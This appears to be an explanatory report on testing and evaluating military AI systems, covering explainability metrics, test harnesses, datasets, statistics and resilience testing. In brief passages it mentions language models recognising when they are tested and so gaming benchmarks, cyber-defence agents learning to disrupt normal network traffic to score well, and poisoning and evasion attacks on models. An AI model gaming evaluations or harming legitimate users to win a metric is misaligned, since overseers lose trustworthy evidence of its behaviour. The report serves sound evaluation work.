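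The test lead completes the checklist with the programme manager, and the answers change the test plan. If the programme has defined the limits of its hardware, testers test up to those limits. If it hasn't, they test until the hardware fails. If there is no procedure for swapping the model, testers request a live demonstration of retraining and redeployment. This is sensible because a gap in the paperwork leads to a more demanding test. But the checklist assesses how well a programme has prepared, and its examples contain no pass marks for the system. The invented programme could tick the item on explainable models without finding out whether any analyst understood the detector. In September 2025, Pomales and Charnetzki were still seeking partners to validate the measure in pilots.

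The TAID Working Group proposes a score for explainability, based on how well a piece of information answers a fixed set of basic questions. It cites *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021), which calls its measure the Degree of Explainability, or DoX. A user lists the aspects that need explaining, and software combines each with question words such as "why", "how" and "when". The software extracts details from the explanatory text, uses a language model to estimate how relevant each detail is to each question, and adds up the results. The score is the average over questions and aspects.

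Sovrano and Vitali tested DoX on a credit approval system and a heart disease predictor. Adding the output of an explanation method to the credit system's display raised its DoX score from 0.46 to 1.52. In a second experiment, with a different list of aspects, adding 58 web pages about credit raised the score from 1.19 to 18.75. For the heart disease predictor, adding 103 web pages raised it from 0.21 to 21.59. People with the extra pages did better in a quiz on questions that the original display couldn't answer, such as what LDL cholesterol is. This is some evidence that DoX tracks how many questions a text can answer, but not that anyone became better at predicting when the model would be wrong. Adding enough background reading about haze and cameras might raise the invented detector's score in the same way.

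The score also does not measure whether the explanation is true. It has no fixed maximum or agreed threshold, and it varies with the language model used to calculate it. A static document of more than 50 printed pages gets the same score as an interactive tool built on the same material. These limits would make DoX a poor acceptance test for a military system. Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge the limits and offer DoX as a cheap aid during development that cannot fully replace user studies.

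Other entries in the TAID Working Group's list are even weaker. The suggested metrics for interpretability include LIME, which is a technique for producing explanations rather than a metric. The method for scoring transparency comes from a software vendor's blog. The list defines predictability, the property closest to the fourth invented requirement, but gives "None" under metrics.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, set a stricter standard. They define an explainable system as one with the means to produce an explanation of something, for a particular audience, in a context and with a goal. They argue that information should count as an explanation only if it is provably correct and measurably helps its audience understand. This rules out both easy substitutes. But proving correctness requires a correct model of the system. Such a model may be feasible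 for the smart coffee machine they use as an illustration, but nobody has a comparable account, in terms an analyst could follow, of how a trained vision model reaches its outputs. A buyer can already require that explanations measurably help their audience, but should treat proof of correctness as a research goal.

It also helps to specify what kind of explanation is needed. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) classifies explanations by source, depth and scope. Source is whether the explanation comes from the decision process itself or is post-hoc. Depth is whether it covers only the features the model used, or also how training produced the model. In the paper's example, a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, and its owners would want to know what in the training caused this because that may suggest where else the system will make the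 same mistake. Scope is whether the explanation justifies one decision or teaches people how the model behaves in general. The paper's references stop at 2018, so the scheme reflects the field before large language models.

In these terms, a heat map over one truck is a post-hoc account of features that justifies a single decision. The fourth invented requirement is about errors the analyst hasn't seen yet, so it needs an explanation meant for teaching. A buyer who noticed this mismatch could reject a heat map on its own, or ask for examples of typical failures alongside it, before paying for a trial with 84 analysts. The buyer couldn't use the scheme to tell whether the better-matched explanation works, because Sheh and Monteath leave metrics to future work.

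### Requirements that conflict

Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. In the invented system, a lower cut-off for the detector's scores would find more trucks but also mark more roofs as trucks. After an outage, live video and the backlog of records share the same radio link, so sending the video first helps recovery but may break the one-hour limit on traceability. Better detection can also conflict with explainability. If the old model missed most vehicles in deep shade, analysts could learn to expect those misses. If a new model misses fewer vehicles but in no obvious pattern, its explanation may fail the test.

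Explanations also take time to read, and the TAID Working Group warns against overburdening users with information. The invented contract could limit how much the explanation may slow analysts down. Choosing a simpler kind of model does not reliably solve this problem. Sheh and Monteath note that explainability often reduces performance or takes more development effort, and that a decision tree can break a simple diagonal boundary into so many if-then rules that the tree is no more informative than a neural network's weights.

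The conflict between fast updates and thorough tests is greatest for explainability. In an example from the TAID Working Group, an enemy camouflages anti-aircraft missile batteries overnight, and an aircraft's model needs retraining before the next mission. A test harness could rerun the detection test by morning. Nobody could repeat an experiment with dozens of analysts in that time, yet retraining may have changed the errors those analysts learned to predict. Evidence for explainability therefore goes out of date faster than anyone can renew it, unless the programme limits how often it updates the model or accepts a weaker check between full trials.

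This is one reason to leave some requirements without a number. Another is that contractors work towards whatever the contract measures. Obaidi and colleagues also warn that overspecified requirements can become infeasible or too restrictive. The TAID Working Group considers qualitative benchmarks pivotal in developing and evaluating human-machine teams, although it also wants predictive computer models because repeated trials are slow. For example, it requires displays to give clear and unambiguous feedback about who is in control, and a percentage would add little to that requirement.

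A system can still fail a requirement of this kind if the contract says who will judge the system and on what evidence. For the invented detector, three analysts from outside the programme might watch ten shift handovers. The display would fail if any of them could point to a moment when it was unclear whether a colleague had already accepted a mark. The same panel could review the explanation after each update, and the programme could repeat the full experiment only for major new versions.

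## What does a test harness do?

A programme that has written pass marks into a contract still has to measure the system against them, and measure it again whenever the model changes. A test harness does most of this measuring. In March 2026 the US Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose a harness that could test any supplier's AI. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’*, the agencies wanted the project, called MYSTIC DEPOT, to include a model interface, an execution engine, a scoring system, a reporting layer and continuous monitoring.

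### From the model to the report

The interface passes inputs to the model and collects its outputs. Models differ in the image size they accept and the way they list their boxes, so engineers write a small adapter for each one. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024) sets out requirements for a harness for the Pentagon's operational test office. This harness needs only to send the model one example at a time and receive its output, so a supplier can host the model and keep its weights secret, but testers then have to send their test data to the supplier.

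Where the interface connects also determines which parts of the system are tested. If the harness sends clean frames directly to the invented detector, the test skips the video encoder and the radio link, and the score measures only the model. Connecting at the camera tests more of the system but makes it harder to tell which component failed. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that the government sometimes cannot query the model inside a system separately, in which case testers cannot connect directly to the model.

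The execution engine runs the cases with a fixed model version, fixed settings and, where the software uses random numbers, a fixed starting number, so that a second run gives the same result. It also needs a rule for scoring crashes. Suppose the example detector succeeds on 90 of 100 clips, fails on five and crashes on five. An engine that drops the crashed clips reports 94.7%, and one that counts them as failures reports 90%. The engine should also run the version of the model that will be used in flight. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, and the Department of Defense manual tells testers to consider how compression affects performance.

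The scoring system compares the outputs with labels that people have added to the test data. For a detector, it must first decide whether a box matches a vehicle. A common rule is:

overlap score = area that both boxes share / total area that the two boxes cover

A score of 0.5 or more usually counts as a match. For example, if a truck is 10 pixels long and 5 wide, and a box of the same size sits 3 pixels too far along its length, the score is 35/65, or 0.54, which is a match. If the box moves one more pixel, a difference an analyst would hardly notice, the score drops to 30/70, or 0.43, and the harness records both a missed truck and a false alarm.

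Recall, the share of vehicles that the detector marks, says nothing about false alarms. Precision does:

precision = correct marks / all marks

If the hypothetical detector draws 465 boxes and 372 of them mark vehicles, its precision is 80% and an analyst has 93 false marks to reject. Overall accuracy can be very misleading when the event or object to be detected is rare. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a model that always predicts no imminent terrorist attack, which would be almost perfectly accurate but useless. The guidebook also questions the use of scores that combine precision and recall, such as the popular F1 score, because they treat the two as equally important, which is true of few missions.

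MYSTIC DEPOT's reporting layer must present results that are "easily understood and can be acted upon by decision makers", Peck reported in Military Times. A single number is the easiest to understand but leaves out the most detail. A good report on the invented detector would give the number of vehicles each score is based on and link to the frames where the detector missed vehicles.

Continuous monitoring in MYSTIC DEPOT includes automatically loading and testing new models. Monitoring a fielded system is harder because nobody labels live video, so the software cannot calculate recall. It can track substitutes, such as the number of marks per hour, but a drop in marks could mean either that the detector is failing or that fewer trucks are on the road. Somebody has to label a sample of recent video to find out which.

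Freeman and colleagues describe test harnesses for ordinary classifiers as fairly straightforward software engineering. They wrote a simple prototype in Python that loads a trained model and a dataset and calculates standard scores. They found that whole AI-enabled systems and generative models need more research, because people and other systems affect the results and the right measures are less clear.

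### The developer's harness and the buyer's

A developer can build a harness into the product's development process so that every retrained version goes through the tests before release. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) recommended this in its 2024 *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* because developers were retraining models more and more often. The Pentagon's manual also requires operational testers to automate their tests as far as possible, including regression tests, which check that an update has not broken something that used to work.

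Regression tests are most useful when they compare versions case by case, because a higher total can hide new failures. Suppose the invented detector found 372 of 400 vehicles before an update and finds 374 after it. The new version may find 22 vehicles that the old one missed but miss 20 that the old one found. If those 20 are all white vans, the loss may matter more than the gain.

A built-in harness has a weakness, because the supplier usually picks the cases and the scoring rules. A buyer with its own harness can test every bidder's system on the same unseen cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Pentagon to lead testing instead of leaving that to suppliers, partly because its own staff know the classified threats and unusual cases that outsiders would struggle to reproduce. The memo also calls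 for tests after deployment, though it acknowledges that nobody agrees on how often to run them.

A buyer's harness must fit many products, so it may miss faults in the features that make one product different. It makes sense to use the supplier's harness to check every update and the buyer's for acceptance decisions, with occasional reruns to check that the two agree.

### What MYSTIC DEPOT asked for

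The two agencies asked for a buyer's harness. It had to give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", work across many programmes, and run on unclassified networks, classified clouds and machines with no outside connection. It also had to simulate damaged networks and launch automated attacks on the models under test.

The request covered benchmarks as well as the harness. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Companies had to propose a method for working out which abilities a mission needs, breaking them into measurable tasks and deciding what counts as a good score. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, the reference scores were to come from open models. A score of 70 means little unless the buyer knows whether a freely available model gets 40 or 69. The benchmarks also had to resist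 gaming, which is harder now that some language models can recognise when they are being tested.

Existing benchmarks would be inadequate for testing military AI. One reason, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, is that a better military decision can't be priced by the labour it saves. Software fixes can be roughly priced this way, as in SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark that tests whether language models can fix real software problems.

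The most demanding part of the request was a comparison of people alone, AI alone and the two together, with the stated aim of learning whether teams "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". Suppose analysts alone find 84% of the vehicles in a set of clips, the invented detector alone finds 90%, and analysts using the detector find 87% because they reject some of its correct marks. Testing only the detector would miss this problem. The Federation of American Scientists describes a similar problem in an American air combat programme, where expert test pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

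The invented team fails the request's standard because the detector does better alone than with the analysts. That standard may be wrong here, because an analyst has to check each mark before it reaches the targeting cell. The practical choice is between analysts with the detector and analysts without it, and they do better with it. The harness should report results for the detector alone, the analysts alone, and the two together, so that people who know the mission can choose which comparison to use.

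Companies had until 24 March to respond. By early December 2026 neither agency appeared to have announced a contract or published results, though an unannounced contract is possible. Such a request does not commit the government to buying anything. Under the Defense Innovation Unit's published terms for this kind of solicitation, it "may result" in an agreement to build a prototype, and the unit invites full proposals only if it has the money. MYSTIC DEPOT is good evidence of what officials thought they lacked, but it does not yet show how well such a harness works.

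### The Pentagon's open-source libraries

The Pentagon had tried to standardise its test software before. According to *CDAO JATIC*, an account by the contractor Kitware, Pentagon programmes each built their own tools, with little assurance that these were mature or would work together. CDAO responded with the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of Python libraries that testers can combine into a harness. JATIC covers tests of models rather than whole systems. It began with image classification and object detection, so it was meant for products like the invented detector.

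Each library handles a different part of testing. MAITE provides a standard interface for models, data and scores. NRTK alters images in ways that imitate real sensors and conditions. RealLabel uses a model's outputs to find likely mistakes in the human labels. If a labeller overlooked a truck, a detector that correctly marks it is scored as raising a false alarm. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* explains that testers can plug NRTK's altered images into MAITE and measure how far a model's performance falls. Testers of the invented detector could degrade copies of clear footage instead of waiting for bad weather.

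The artificial images would still have to resemble real ones. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests one check, principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. If the real and artificial images vary in very different directions, the artificial ones are probably flawed.

JATIC was still available in 2026, and CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page listed it as a current resource that July, but its standing inside the Pentagon is hard to judge. Anyone can download its explanation library, PyPI's *xaitk jatic*, under an open licence. A company, helped by volunteers, now maintains OpenTeams' *Checkmaite*, an application built to connect the JATIC tools. The application's focus has widened beyond JATIC.

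In 2025 the Pentagon moved CDAO, the office behind the programme, under the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts feared this would sideline its work, while Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said it had let the office move faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). A link on an official page is weak evidence that a programme still has money and staff. If the programme closed, its openly licensed code would still be available, but someone would have to keep it working with newer models.

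### Four datasets, one of them secret

A harness is only as good as the cases it runs. The Department of Defense manual divides data into four sets.

| Dataset | Use | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusting the model's weights | Yes |
| Validation | Checking progress and choosing settings, such as the number of layers | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model | Yes |
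| Independent test | Measuring performance on unseen cases | No |

According to the Department of Defense guidebook, developers commonly set aside 10 to 30% of their data for testing and may divide that share between the last two sets.

A fourth set is withheld because the developer learns from the third, even though the model does not. Suppose a developer makes 50 versions of the invented detector, each of which truly finds 90% of vehicles, and scores them all on the same 400 vehicles. Chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 50 will score about 93%. If their errors overlap, the gap between that score and the true rate will be smaller but will not disappear. The developer may keep the best version and report its score in good faith, but that score is too high, because the same version would average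 90% on data that played no part in the choice.

The manual requires that the independent set share no instance with the others, but this rule doesn't keep nearly identical video frames out of different sets. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart count as different instances even though they look almost the same. If one is in the training data and the other in the independent test, the detector can score well by memorizing. Splitting the footage by flight, or better still by place and date, avoids this.

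Under the manual, the programme manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test sets. But if the model runs on the supplier's computers, the first test sends the secret frames to the supplier. By contrast, in a programme that the civilian agency NIST (2026) launched in July, developers volunteer their models and NIST runs them on hidden data in a closed environment. MYSTIC DEPOT requires a harness that works without an outside connection, which would allow the same arrangement for secret data.

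Language models are more likely to have seen their test data, because developers train them on so much public text. Freeman and colleagues expected practically all public test data to end up in training data, and recommended that the Pentagon build a private test set for each task. Private sets also become less useful over time, because developers learn something about the test from every score that testers pass back. CDAO's testers advised saving some data for later use, because a programme will "almost certainly" split its data wrongly the first time.

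### Choosing the cases

Random footage contains mostly ordinary scenes, so the Pentagon's manual names three techniques for finding trouble more efficiently.

Differential testing gives the same input to similar systems and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. For example, a tester runs one clip through the old and new versions of the invented detector and inspects every vehicle that only one of them marks. This needs no labels, so it can cover far more video than people could annotate. It misses errors that both versions make, and such errors are likely to be common if the versions learned from the same data.

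Fuzz testing feeds the system random or unexpected inputs. For example, a tester corrupts random bytes in the video file and checks whether the detector crashes or draws boxes on the noise. This is good at finding weaknesses in the software around the model, but it shows less about how well the model detects objects, because random damage rarely looks like anything a camera would record.

Combinatorial testing systematically covers the interactions between conditions. For example, a tester makes sure that the clips include every pairing of weather and road surface. Five conditions with four settings each produce 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings at least once. In ordinary software, where a given pair either triggers a bug or doesn't, those 16 tests may find most of the bugs. A learned model, however, might detect seven out of ten trucks at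 dusk on gravel. One clip cannot reveal that rate, so each pair needs many examples.

The same idea gives a way to check a dataset before running any test:

coverage = pairs of settings present in the data / pairs that could occur

Freeman and colleagues demonstrated that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its variety. They simulated two sets of radio signals, each containing 1.1 million examples. The set drawn from narrow ranges of frequency, bandwidth and signal strength covered 17.5% of the possible pairs of conditions, while the set drawn from the full ranges covered all of them. They also counted the pairs present in one dataset and absent from another, and found that a model did worse on test signals whose pairs were missing from its training data. Testers can use this measure to make a test deliberately easy or hard. But it counts only the conditions that someone has listed. If nobody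 lists dust plumes, a dataset can have full coverage even when every truck in it has a plume behind it.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the invented detector finds 372 of 400 vehicles in clear imagery, which is 93%, and 34 of 40 in haze, which is 85%. The invented contract requires 90% and 80%. Both scores are above the line, but another sample of vehicles would have given somewhat different scores, and a confidence interval shows how different. The Wilson interval suits proportions like these. If p is the observed share, n the number of vehicles and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

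[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable near 100%. If the detector found 40 of 40 vehicles, it would give an interval of zero width, implying no uncertainty. Wilson's formula would give an interval of about 91% to 100%.

For clear imagery, the interval runs from 90.1% to about 95%, so the detector passes, but one more missed vehicle would have put the lower end below 90%. For haze, the interval runs from about 71% to 93%, so the test does not show whether the detector meets the 80% requirement.

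A score of 85% passes if the contract requires only that the score reach 80%. Under that rule, a detector that truly finds 75% of vehicles in haze has about a 30% chance of passing on a sample of 40, and about a two in three chance of passing at least once in three tries with fresh samples. The contract should therefore say whether the score or the lower end of the interval has to clear the threshold, and how many attempts the contractor gets.

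If the score in haze stayed at 85%, about 250 vehicles would bring the lower end of the interval up to 80%. But a detector whose true rate is 85% will score below 85% about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the programme would need about 470 vehicles, nearly twelve times as many as it had. Hazy footage with labelled vehicles is scarce, so samples tend to be small in the conditions where testers most need more data.

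These calculations treat each vehicle as an independent trial, but vehicles in the same clip share the light, the road and the camera angle, so the detector tends to find or miss them together. Suppose the 400 vehicles in clear air came from 20 clips of 20 vehicles each, with a correlation of 0.1 within clips. The correction for repeated measurements is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of vehicles per clip and ρ is the correlation. It equals 2.9 here, so the 400 vehicles provide about as much information as 138 independent ones. The interval widens to about 87% to 96%, and the detector no longer passes.

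Rare failures need much larger samples. Suppose the contract also says that the invented system must attach the wrong map coordinates to fewer than 1 in 1,000 marks. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, they need about 4,740 in total. Marks from a single flight don't count as separate trials, because a badly aligned camera would shift all of them together. Strictly speaking, testers must also restart the count from zero whenever the model is retrained.

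### Beyond the tested cases

In the invented clear-air test, the detector missed 28 vehicles. The harness can list them, and an engineer might notice that 20 were in deep shade. Shade may have caused those misses, or the cause may be something else the shaded vehicles had in common, such as being smaller or parked. To find out, the engineer could brighten the same frames, run them again and see whether the detector finds the vehicles. The harness makes this experiment easy to run, but a person first has to suspect that shade is the cause.

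The score also counts every miss equally, though one of the missed vehicles may have been the only one that mattered that day. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not reflect how a system performs in operations, and CDAO's testers told programmes to expect their first choice of metrics to be wrong.

No theory predicts how a learned model behaves between or beyond the tested points, so the Department of Defense guidebook concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many such models. The confidence interval does not cover untested conditions, because it accounts only for chance variation among vehicles like those in the sample. If all 400 vehicles came from desert roads, then 90% to 95% is an estimate for desert roads. Testing another 4,000 desert vehicles would narrow that range but would not show how the detector performs in a town.

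## How is resilience tested?

Testers have to disrupt a system on purpose to measure how far its performance falls and how quickly it recovers. They stage four kinds of disruption: natural change (weather, new terrain, worn sensors), lost or degraded networks (such as a jammed radio link), human error, and deliberate attacks on a model's inputs or training data.

### Weather, terrain and worn sensors

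Altering clear footage, as the NRTK library does, costs less than flying the system somewhere new, and the old labels still apply because the vehicles stay where they were. To imitate haze, software often uses a standard formula for scattered light:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t)

Here, I is the altered pixel, J is its value in clear air, A is the colour of the haze, and t is the share of light that gets through. When t is 0.25, haze makes up three-quarters of the mixture.

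In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) used this formula and others to test three detectors that search drone images for missing people. The task is civilian but close to the invented one, because both involve small objects seen from above. They fixed each detector's cut-off using clear images, as a crew would before a mission, and then simulated nine conditions, each at three strengths. The worst low-light setting, roughly a dim dusk, cut the light to about 1/22 of normal, and none of the detectors found anyone in it. On 300 real night images, 2 out of 759 people were found.

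Rain did far less damage, reducing the same detectors' recall by at most 11% on one of the two datasets. Thick smoke and thick dust reduced image contrast almost equally, yet one detector found 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% in dust. The invented contract therefore has to specify the haze's composition as well as its thickness. Otherwise, a contractor could pass the test in smoke and deliver a detector that misses nearly everyone in dust.

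Retraining on moderately dark images raised recall in the worst light by 6 to 19 percentage points, but it made the detectors worse in some other conditions, and the gain did not carry over to real night images. Altered footage seems more useful for finding a weakness than for proving that engineers have fixed it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran everything on one consumer graphics card, so cost is not a good reason to skip such a test.

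The closest military evidence comes from the Dutch research organisation TNO. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested models that match pictures to written descriptions. The models had to identify which of 18 types of military vehicle each picture showed while grey marks covered between 0% and 100% of it. Small scattered marks imitated snow and rain, and large blocks imitated a vehicle emerging from behind a building. The robustness score was the average accuracy across all levels of coverage divided by the accuracy on unmarked pictures.

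One experiment compared an untuned model with two versions that the team had trained further on military vehicles. In the table below, the third column is the average accuracy across all levels of snow, which is the product of the first two columns.

| Version | Accuracy on clean pictures | Robustness score in snow | Average accuracy in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
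| Only the final layer tuned | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Whole model tuned | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |

The fully tuned model did at least as well as the untuned one at every level of snow, yet the untuned model had the best robustness score of the three. The fully tuned model scored lower only because its accuracy started higher and fell further. Tuning only the final layer made the model less accurate: with snow covering 30% of the picture, that version named 43.1% of the vehicles correctly, compared with 49.1% for the untuned one. A buyer who defines robustness as how little performance falls should therefore also ask for the absolute figures. The team had only about 50 pictures of each vehicle and ran each test once, so small differences mean little.

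*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) points out that developers mostly build and test drone-detection systems in clear air. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a set of drone images used for military detection, and made greyscale, thermal, night and obscured versions of the images.

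Worn or faulty sensors get less attention than weather. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists sensor noise, gaps in the data and faulty equipment among the problems a fielded model will face. Testers of the hypothetical detector could add dead pixels and scratches to recorded video. They should also fly a few cameras that have already spent a year in sandy conditions, because nobody can list in advance every way a camera ages.

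### Failing links and mistaken operators

*Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023) reports one analyst's advice to assume that communications will fail in places. To test for this, engineers can send recorded video to the ground station through software that reduces the link's bandwidth, delays the data or drops part of it. They then cut the link completely and restore it. If the video is labelled, the test harness can calculate recall for each minute of the test.

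The length of each cut matters as well as the total length. The invented system might survive ten one-minute cuts but fail after a single ten-minute cut, because the drone's memory fills up and it discards the oldest video. Testers also need to check what the analyst's screen shows during a cut. If it shows the last good frame without warning that it is four minutes old, the analyst may report a truck that has already left.

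Human error is easy to stage, though the trials need real users. A tester can load the wrong terrain map or set the detector's cut-off far too high, then see whether the system rejects the input, warns someone or keeps running. Testers can also slip known false marks into the analysts' queue and count how many the analysts accept, both early in a shift and at its end. Missed vehicles are harder for analysts to catch because, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani note, an empty frame looks the same whether the ground is empty or the detector has failed.

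### Adding up the loss

Suppose the video link to the hypothetical detector degrades for 10 minutes and recall falls from 93% to 60%. The link then returns, but it also has to carry a backlog of records, so recall climbs back steadily over the next 20 minutes. On a graph of recall against time, the loss is a rectangle followed by a triangle:

loss = 0.33 × 10 + ½ × 0.33 × 20 = 6.6 recall-minutes

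One recall-minute is the loss that occurs when a perfect detector finds nothing for a minute. If two vehicles a minute use the road, the disruption causes about 13 extra misses.

The loss of 6.6 recall-minutes would barely show in an average over an eight-hour shift, which would fall only from 93% to 91.6%, still above the 90% in the invented contract. The system would also meet the contract's recovery requirement, because recall is back at 90% about 18 minutes after the link returns. But if a convoy of 30 trucks drove past during the ten bad minutes, the detector would miss about 12 of them instead of 2.

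The total loss also leaves out how far recall fell and how long it took to recover. A complete blackout of about seven minutes gives the same total loss of 6.6 recall-minutes, but a commander might plan for it quite differently. A useful test report would show the whole curve, or at least its lowest point and the recovery time beside the total.

US Army researchers have used the same kind of area to measure how vehicles withstand cyber attacks. Ellis, Parker and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*, define resilience as average functionality over the mission:

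R = (1/T) × ∫ F(t) dt

F(t) is how well the system is working at time t, and T is the length of the mission. Researchers connected real vehicle electronics to a simulated military truck and imitated malware that left the engine's cooling fan running. The fan uses about 50 horsepower, so fuel efficiency dropped until a defensive program detected the abnormal temperature and reinstalled the fan controller's software. In two runs with different start times, the attack reduced the area under the fuel-efficiency curve by 10.76% and 11.42% over the affected period. The similar results suggest that the measurement is repeatable, although two runs are very few.

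Fuel efficiency is also only loosely related to what a commander cares about. In *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent*, Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) describe a military simulation in which one attack halved a system's performance with no significant effect on the mission. They would prefer to measure the mission itself, but acknowledge that this is harder. They see a worse flaw in the area measure, which mixes the strength of the system with the strength of the attack. The invented detector would look more resilient after a gentle jamming test than after a harsh one. Ligo and colleagues suggest plotting functionality against the attacker's effort instead of time. Until there is a way to measure that effort, a buyer comparing two products can at least put both through the same disruption.

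### What the safeguards cost

Designers try to shrink the lost area with safeguards, but each safeguard has drawbacks that testers also have to measure. One common safeguard is a monitor that scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score is too high. Suppose a monitor checks the video once a minute, catches 80% of disrupted minutes and wrongly flags 2% of normal ones. If the half-hour disruption above happens in one shift out of ten, those ten shifts contain 30 disrupted minutes and 4,770 normal ones. The analysts would get 24 correct alarms and about 95 false ones, and might soon start ignoring the alarms.

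An alarm can also switch the system to a simpler mode. For the hypothetical detector, this could be a small model on board the drone that sends only coordinates and finds 75% of vehicles whatever the state of the link. If it took over at exactly the right moments, it would save about 2.2 recall-minutes in each disruption. But its recall is 18 percentage points lower than the main model's in normal conditions, so 95 one-minute false alarms would lose about 17 recall-minutes. By this measure, the fallback helps only if the monitor wrongly flags fewer than about 1 normal minute in 400. A commander might still choose to use it if missing a convoy in the worst ten minutes would matter more than many small losses.

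A related design for vehicles and aircraft is often called runtime assurance. A simple program monitors the complex one and passes control to a trusted backup when the complex one approaches a safety limit. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends runtime assurance, along with adversarial testing and failure path testing. Testers need to count unnecessary switches as well as missed ones, because a vehicle that repeatedly stops for shadows may not reach its destination.

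Handing control to a person works only if they have time to understand what is happening. For example, a hypothetical ground vehicle might be travelling at 40 kilometres an hour while its remote operator is looking at another screen. If the operator needs eight seconds to understand the problem, the vehicle travels almost 90 metres in that time. The clock in such a test should stop when the operator takes the right action, because pressing "acknowledge" takes a second and shows little about whether the operator understands the problem. According to the guidebook, removing human control moves responsibility for safety from the user to designers, developers and testers. A late handover returns that responsibility to the user when there is little time to act.

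Reverting to an earlier model helps when an update caused the problem, but not when conditions such as fog caused it. Switching models also takes time. In the Army's simulated truck, the fan controller was offline for 20 seconds while its software reloaded, a delay that is tolerable for a fan but probably not for steering. Reverting also restores the older model's mistakes. If an enemy corrupted the training data a year ago, last month's model may have the same fault as the current one. Testers should rehearse the switch on fielded equipment and run the older model against current test data, because other parts of the system may have changed.

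### Britain's test of cyber defenders

The British programme Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) built the cost of a safeguard into its test process. The defence laboratory Dstl funded the programme, which developed software agents that respond on their own to cyber attacks on military networks and vehicles. It ran for four years to March 2025 and paid for more than £20 million of research, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025). Frazer-Nash led the work on the agents, and QinetiQ ran the evaluations.

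The evaluators scored each agent by whether the network's users could still meet their mission objectives, which is close to what Ligo and colleagues wanted. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes the comparisons. The team measured the network with neither attack nor defence, under attack, and then with the agent trying to restore it. They also ran the agent without an attack to see what harm it did, and tried it in different scenarios.

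The run without an attack is worth including in other tests, because an agent could stop every intruder by disconnecting half the network and still score very well in a test that contained only intruders. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that agents may learn to disrupt normal traffic in this way if their training environment has no ordinary users.

QinetiQ first tested agents in a simulation, then tested the best one in a more realistic copy of a military network. This exposed differences in how the two environments were set up and suggested that more varied training would make the agents more robust. QinetiQ's account gives no scores, so outsiders can judge the test process but not the agents. Moving agents between environments is still difficult. *ARENA* (2026) points out that an agent can miss the same attack when a different network records it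 in another format. It proposes changing the attacker, the network, the agent's software and the policy checks one at a time, so that evaluators can tell why an agent failed.

### Deliberate attacks

Evasion attacks alter a model's input during use so that it misses or mislabels something. Other attacks extract information about the model or its data. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data so that the model makes errors, perhaps only on one kind of object. Poisoning can be especially hard to find by testing, because the model may still score well on every ordinary case. For the invented detector, testers might use differential testing, comparing its outputs with those of a second model trained only on data of known origin.

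In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme on such attacks. According to DARPA (2019), earlier defences targeted specific, predefined attacks, and GARD was meant to produce broader defences. The programme produced Armory, a public testbed in which researchers can run the same attacks on different defences and repeat the results. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and that DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

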